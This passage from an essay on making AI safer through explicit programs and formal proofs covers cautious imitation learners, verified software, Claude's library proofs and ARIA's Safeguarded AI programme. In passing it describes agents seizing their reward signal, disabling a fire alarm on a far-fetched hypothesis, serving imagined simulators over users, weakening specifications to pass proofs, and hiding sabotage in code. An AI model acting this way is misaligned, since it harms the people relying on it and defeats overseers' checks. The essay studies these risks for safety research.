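where V(h, a) is the value of the outcome that hypothesis h predicts for action a. People could then accept a world model too large to read, as long as they could read V. WorldCoder, with its separate functions for the next state and the reward, works roughly like this. A language model stores its knowledge and its dispositions in the same weights, so nobody can simply replace one and keep the other.

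Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* agrees that a deeper understanding of intelligence could make systems safer by letting designers choose wisely what the systems optimise, but doubts that a simple algorithm makes the target easier to identify. In its first stage of training, a transformer has a clear official target, predicting the next piece of text, but that target doesn't fully describe what the trained network does.

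If the goal is to keep people safe, V also has to identify the people in each predicted state. This is easy in WorldCoder's games, because the states already consist of labelled objects. A model that learns from camera images might have no single variable for a person, or might represent someone as many patches of colour. Even if the designer finds the right variable, the learner may later reorganise its model, and V will then refer to nothing or to the wrong thing. AIXI avoids this problem by valuing a reward signal that is part of its input. That is easy to define, but an agent can then get a high score by taking control of the signal.

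Things are especially hard to locate in arbitrary programs. Two programs can make identical predictions with completely different internal variables, and no general procedure can decide whether a given variable will always track people. A Solomonoff-style learner would also have many hypotheses at once, and V would have to work in every one with significant weight. A Bayesian network with named variables makes this much easier, provided the names are accurate and the designer included the variables that matter.

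An agent with a harmless goal can still act harmfully if its world model is strange. Suppose V counts the units of electricity an agent saves in an office, and the agent could save 300 units by ordinary means. It also assigns a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that the office is a simulation whose operators will save a billion units elsewhere if the agent turns off the fire alarm. This adds 1,000 units to the expected value of turning off the alarm, so the agent does it. A reviewer who read only V would see nothing wrong. If the designer caps V at 1,000 units, the strange hypothesis adds only 0.001 units. But the cap does not help if that hypothesis has most of the probability, as in the malign-prior argument.

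The reviewer of Mark Xu's essay describes a similar case, in which an assistant wants to help whoever summoned it. The assistant concludes that simulators summoned it and sets out to serve them instead of the people in front of it. A commenter replies that people don't usually act on such abstract reasoning, and suggests that an AI system should look for a plan that seems good in every respect, or stop and ask when its motives conflict.

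### Deferring when hypotheses disagree

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda developed a precise rule of this kind in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). Their learner imitates a person. It ranks its hypotheses about what the person would do from most to least probable, and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The learner's probability of taking an action is the lowest that any of the kept hypotheses assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the person to act.

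Suppose the person is a clerk who approves or rejects expense claims, and the learner has three hypotheses about a new claim.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Approve | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 95% | 5% |
| B | 30% | 90% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 5% | 95% |

If α is 0.05, all three hypotheses stay on the list. The learner approves the claim 5% of the time, rejects it 5% of the time, and asks the clerk the other 90% of the time. A learner using an ordinary Bayesian average would approve it 84.5% of the time. If α is 0.2, hypothesis C drops out, and the learner asks only 5% of the time.

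As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, the learner never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the clerk would. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove an upper limit on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely if the clerk had been in charge throughout. The learner doesn't need to be told which events are dangerous. It also asks fewer questions over time, because each answer shifts weight away from the hypotheses that predicted it poorly.

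The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be in the class, and α to be small enough for that hypothesis to stay on the list. The reviewer of Mark Xu's essay sees a dilemma for any system that pauses when its hypotheses conflict. The system will never do anything if it pauses at every small conflict, but if it ignores unlikely hypotheses, it will ignore the true one when malign ones are a million times more probable. A very small α would protect the learner, but the learner might then ask so many questions that it saved the person little work. Imitation also limits the system to what a person can demonstrate.

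The method is more practical in a restricted class of hypotheses, where nobody has reason to expect malign ones. Explicit models have an advantage there, because a computer can list every hypothesis above the threshold and find the situations where their predictions differ. Training a network produces only one setting of the weights, and even ten trained networks may all make the same mistake.

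## Proving properties and building a whole system from code

The third safety gain that advocates claim for explicit code is that people can prove properties of a finished program. These proofs depend on their assumptions, as does Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's guarantee for their cautious learner. AI has recently made proofs about programs far easier to produce, and several plans for safe AI rely on them or on careful review of plain code.

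### What a proof establishes

Suppose a program controls the water level in a tank:

```
start with the tank 50% full
every minute:
    if the level is below 90%:  open the inlet    (level rises by 0 to 10 points)
    otherwise:                  close the inlet   (level falls by 5 points)
```

An engineer wants to prove that the tank never overflows. The level starts below 100%. If it is below 90%, it rises by at most 10 points before the next check, so it stays below 100%. If it is between 90% and 100%, it falls. So if the tank has not overflowed by one check, it will not have overflowed by the next, and the same reasoning applies to every later check. Testing could not prove this, because water can flow in at infinitely many rates.

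The proof depends on the figures in brackets, which describe the plumbing. If a storm raises the level by 15 percentage points in a minute, a tank at 89% overflows even though the proof contains no mistake. Engineers call such assumptions the model. The specification is the statement that the tank never overflows. A proof tool can confirm that the program meets the specification if the model is right, but not that the real pipes match the model or that overflowing is the danger people should worry about.

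### Why arbitrary programs resist proof

No method can produce such proofs for every program. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program ever opens the inlet. We could then find out whether some unrelated program P ever stops by running the tool on the program "run P, then open the inlet". This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Nearly every question about what programs eventually do has the same difficulty.

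Proving a property of even one short program can be very hard. One such program starts with a positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. Decades of work had not produced a proof when Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture, used it to warn that a similar loop could easily turn up in a messy program.

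Leahy argues more broadly that people make complicated things secure by restricting how they build them. Programmers who use a suitable formal language and well-understood patterns can often prove a program secure without much trouble, but they will struggle to prove even minimal things about an arbitrary executable file they have downloaded. Leahy therefore doubts that anyone could take 175 billion numbers from an unrestricted training process and prove them safe. Leahy thinks there could instead be methods that reliably produce harmless algorithms because they never generate anything like the Collatz loop.

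Engineers who write software for spacecraft already work this way. A coding standard from JPL, the NASA laboratory that builds planetary probes, forbids recursion and requires every loop that is meant to end to have a limit that a tool can verify. A commenter on Segerie and Gédéon's proposal recommends similar rules for code that AI writes. The Collatz loop would break the rule on loops unless the programmer added a limit. Restricting the inputs can also ensure that the loop ends. Computers have checked the Collatz conjecture for every starting number up to 2^71, so the loop will end in any program that accepts only 64-bit starting numbers and has room for the larger numbers that come up along the way.

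Such restrictions make proofs easier, but they don't ensure that a program's goal is good. A route planner with a limit on every loop can still minimise distance when drivers want to save time.

### Logic programs and neural networks

Deciding whether a logic program or a neural network meets a specification is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case. In practice, though, logic programs are often much easier to verify.

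Many learned logic programs use only Datalog, a restricted language whose rules can relate existing objects but not construct new ones, so the number of possible facts is finite. To check that two valves are never open together, a computer adds the claim that both are open at some moment and looks for a contradiction with the rules. If it finds one, the property holds. For some richer logics, the check always finishes but may take doubly exponential time. A check that takes 2^(2^n) steps needs about 4 billion steps at n = 5 and about 18 quintillion at n = 6.

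Much of the difficulty in proving properties of a neural network comes from units that switch on and off. A common type passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear formula and easy to check, but 300 units have about 10^90 combinations. Exact tools can rule out many combinations at once, and by about 2020 they could handle thousands of units. Approximate tools, which may fail to prove a true property, could handle about 100,000. GPT-3, from 2020, has nearly five million comparable units, along with other components.

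Logic programs also make it easier to say what to prove. If a program has terms for valves and pressures, the specification can use them. An image network receives only pixels, and nobody can define "pedestrian" in pixels. Researchers therefore usually prove narrower claims, for example that slightly changing an image's brightness never changes its label. A logic program that worked directly on pixels would have the same problem, so the advantage depends on having symbolic data.

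Proofs about learned programs are also limited because people usually turn to learning when they can't write down the full rule they want. An engineer with an exact definition of spam would not need to learn a spam filter from examples. Without that definition, a proof can cover only the parts of the filter's behaviour that someone can specify, such as never deleting a message from anyone in the user's address book. The proof about the binary adder that MIPS extracted from a network could be complete because addition has an exact definition.

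### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs took too much work for most software. The standard example of success is seL4, the core of an operating system. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes it as about 8,700 lines of code with a computer-checked proof that it does exactly what its specification says. The verification took 20 person-years.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected language models to change this. It doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because a proof checker rejects every invalid proof and makes the model try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified, so nobody has to trust the model.

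Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and its partner on the project, a company called Theorem, started with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. Software converted each test into a formal specification covering all inputs up to a certain size, and Claude wrote the proof.

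EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports the claim that each of 239 test programs built from the libraries exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without crashing, making a memory-safety error or failing an assertion (a check that programmers put in the code). The table shows the scope of this claim.

| The proofs cover | They do not cover |
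|---|---|
| 239 test programs that call the libraries | Other ways of calling the same libraries |
| Compiled code for RISC-V chips | Versions compiled for other chips |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Programs that do one thing at a time | Programs that run several threads at once |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong answers that trigger no such failure |

*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. A compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. The checker can process proofs too long for anyone to read. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a dangerous one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML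 files. In a separate task, it proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format conforms to the published standard. This is a stronger type of result because the standard specifies what the code must do.

These results weaken part of Leahy's argument. Nobody wrote the 123 libraries with proofs in mind, yet Claude proved something important about their compiled code, in some cases after repairing it. But the programmers had tried to prevent crashes, so there was usually a reason the code wouldn't crash, which Claude could find. A language model's weights weren't designed to have a property that a proof could build on, so making proofs easier to produce helps explicit programs much more than it helps large networks.

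### Wrong models and wrong specifications

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examines bugs in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, such as crashes. The most worrying behaviour of an AI system would be of this kind, since a program can carry out a harmful plan without crashing.

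To rule out such behaviour, someone has to write a fuller specification and often a model of the program. Language models can now write both, but they make mistakes that a proof checker won't catch. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to model how the database Etcd keeps copies of its data in agreement. Claude wrote essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In the same benchmark, models from leading companies scored nearly 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for matching the real code.

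Specifications can go wrong more subtly. In another of their examples, an AI tool had to formalize the claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51, which is false because the right answer is 45. The tool added the assumption that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so the false claim became provable. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug.

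Errors can also occur in the software and hardware that a proof assumes will work correctly. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer fuzz-tested a compression program verified with the proof assistant Lean and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run. Anthropic's project avoided one such risk by verifying compiled code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) points out that the proof still depends on the project's descriptions of the chip and of Linux. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties they have proved.

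People still have to read the specification, and this can take longer than the rest of the work. When the company Succinct used Claude to verify a piece of cryptography, its staff had to compare the basic definitions with the original paper by hand. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that this was the main bottleneck, and that most of the time went on revising Claude's definitions until people could read them. A proof lets reviewers read the specification instead of the whole program, which helps only if the specification is easier to understand. This is the case for a compression format, but may not be for a requirement such as "never harm anyone".

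### Constructability

Segerie and Gédéon's plan, in which language models write an AI system in plain code, relies on review instead of proof. Developers would have to specify the intended behaviour through tests and coding standards. People and other language models would check each change, partly by running the system in simulations. Segerie and Gédéon want many narrow systems that work together, such as one for washing dishes and another for walking the dog. Reviewers would remove dangerous skills before release.

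Segerie and Gédéon point to the chess program Stockfish, which improved by more than 700 rating points while its code stayed about the same length. A player with that advantage is expected to score about 98% against the weaker player. Stockfish made this improvement without deep learning, but it adopted a neural network in 2020. Segerie and Gédéon also estimate how large a program with human-like knowledge would have to be. Someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, the program would have 100 million lines, about as many as Apple's macOS.

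Their prototype had to recognise one kind of flower in photographs. Claude drew up a diagram of how visible features combine into objects. The developers then trained one small network to recognise petals and another to recognise the disk in the middle of a flower, and combined them into a flower-head detector that was right 85% of the time. The full system classified 76% of the photographs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A small network trained in the usual way scored 92%, so the readable design made three times as many errors. Its parts were still networks, so the test provides little evidence about whether plain code could do the job. Language models have become far better at programming since 2024, so a new attempt might do better. One commenter suggested rebuilding a very small story-writing model in code and guaranteeing something about how its parent and child characters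 treat each other.

The main objection is that the AI writing the code might sabotage it. Another commenter brings up the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent. A skilled author can make sabotage look like an ordinary mistake, so reviewers can't rule out sabotage without ruling out all bugs. Segerie and Gédéon assume for now that they can neglect sophisticated deception by the coding model, because they think people overestimate the danger. If that assumption is wrong, the plan loses much of its value, since a deceptive network would be writing the supposedly safe replacement.

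### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues rely on proof more directly in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the tank example, the figures in brackets are the world model.

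The AI system itself could be a neural network. Explicit programs matter here because the world model must be precise enough for proofs, and program induction might help build it. But the replay tests that developers use on code world models show only that a model fits past data.

Specifications would usually set a limit on risk. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Suppose that a proof limits this probability to ε if the world model is right, and that the model has a probability δ of being wrong in some way that matters. The most anyone can then conclude is that

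probability of harm ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the guarantee can only limit the risk to about 1%, however good the proof is. This is the main objection to the framework. Segerie and Gédéon also raise it, arguing that proofs are often unreliable because they need a very detailed and extremely accurate model. A partial remedy is to monitor whether events match the world model and switch to a simple backup controller when they don't, but this works only if the mismatch shows up before the harm occurs.

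A computer would check the proofs, but people would have to check the specification and the assumptions. Ammann expects these to become the main things people need to trust as proofs become easier to produce. People would also have to agree on how much risk is acceptable, and to whom.

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, is backing this approach with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme set out in 2024 to show that leading AI systems could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that allows only verified actions.

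The plan has changed a great deal since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it had stopped choosing a team to train specialised AI for the work because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have the necessary skills. The £18 million set aside for that team went towards tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA later cancelled the next round of demonstrations on physical systems and shifted the programme's focus to cybersecurity, saying that fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

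Ammann, who has since taken over as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software and later moving to physical systems. One possible demonstration is a verified firewall for the internet connections on which power grids and air traffic control depend. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed some theory projects as closed and others as active, and advertised rolling funding for cybersecurity work. The programme ends in late 2027.

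Rapid AI progress has therefore helped one half of the plan by making proofs much easier to write, but it has hurt the other half by putting powerful systems into use before anyone could build a gatekeeper for them.

### Provably safe systems

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of AI more capable than people, because even a superhuman system cannot do something mathematically impossible. They propose using AI to extract explicit programs from trained networks and to prove that these programs meet human requirements. Simple automatic checkers would examine the proofs, and special hardware would run only programs with valid proofs. People would therefore have to specify the behaviour of the chips and other devices as well as the software.

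Parts of this already exist. seL4 is an operating-system kernel with a proof that its code meets its specification, and MIPS converts very small neural networks into code. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Nobody has proved that a large language model is safe in general.

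The main objection is that a proof rules out an outcome only inside the model. An attacker might tamper with a chip in a way its designers had not described, or persuade an operator to change the requirements. The scheme would also have to cover nearly all the hardware that can run dangerous AI, or developers could use other chips.

Proof seems most promising for containment. Engineers could prove that whatever runs inside a compartment cannot read files outside it, a property they can state precisely. This would improve safety, but it gives no particular reason to prefer program induction, because the compartment works equally well if the program inside is an unreadable network. Explicit programs have an advantage only when people need guarantees about the decisions a system makes with the access it has.

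### Why a developer might accept a weaker system

Developers may have little reason to choose a less capable system just because it is easier to check. Suppose a company could earn £3 million a year more with an opaque system than with a weaker, verified one. The opaque system has a 1% chance each year of a failure that costs £500 million, so the expected damage is £5 million a year, and the verified system is better for society. But if the company had to pay only a tenth of the damage, its expected cost would be £0.5 million a year, and it would choose the opaque system. Full liability would reverse the decision if the company could pay. A regulator or a large customer could do the same by requiring a proof.

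Ammann points out that a proof is also useful only if other people will act on it. A regulator needs evidence that the proof applies to the system the company uses, and companies may want to provide that evidence without revealing their code. Techniques from cryptography might allow this, but they need more work before they can handle systems of this size.

Segerie and Gédéon hope that a checkable system made of plain code will also run faster, learn from less data and be easier to modify. One commenter notes that programmers already take this approach on small tasks whenever they ask an AI tool for a short text-matching rule to replace a trained classifier. The control programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote for games are a more impressive example. They are readable and often beat neural networks, so developers in such cases don't have to sacrifice performance for safety.

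General-purpose assistants are the hardest case because no explicit program comes close to matching them and nobody can write a specification that covers everything they should do. A developer who gave up such an assistant would lose a great deal of capability without getting a full guarantee in return, and might also lose customers to competitors who kept theirs. Segerie and Gédéon's plan therefore depends on an international agreement to keep powerful neural networks inside laboratories. They concede that such an agreement looks very unstable and that the world does not seem to be heading towards one.
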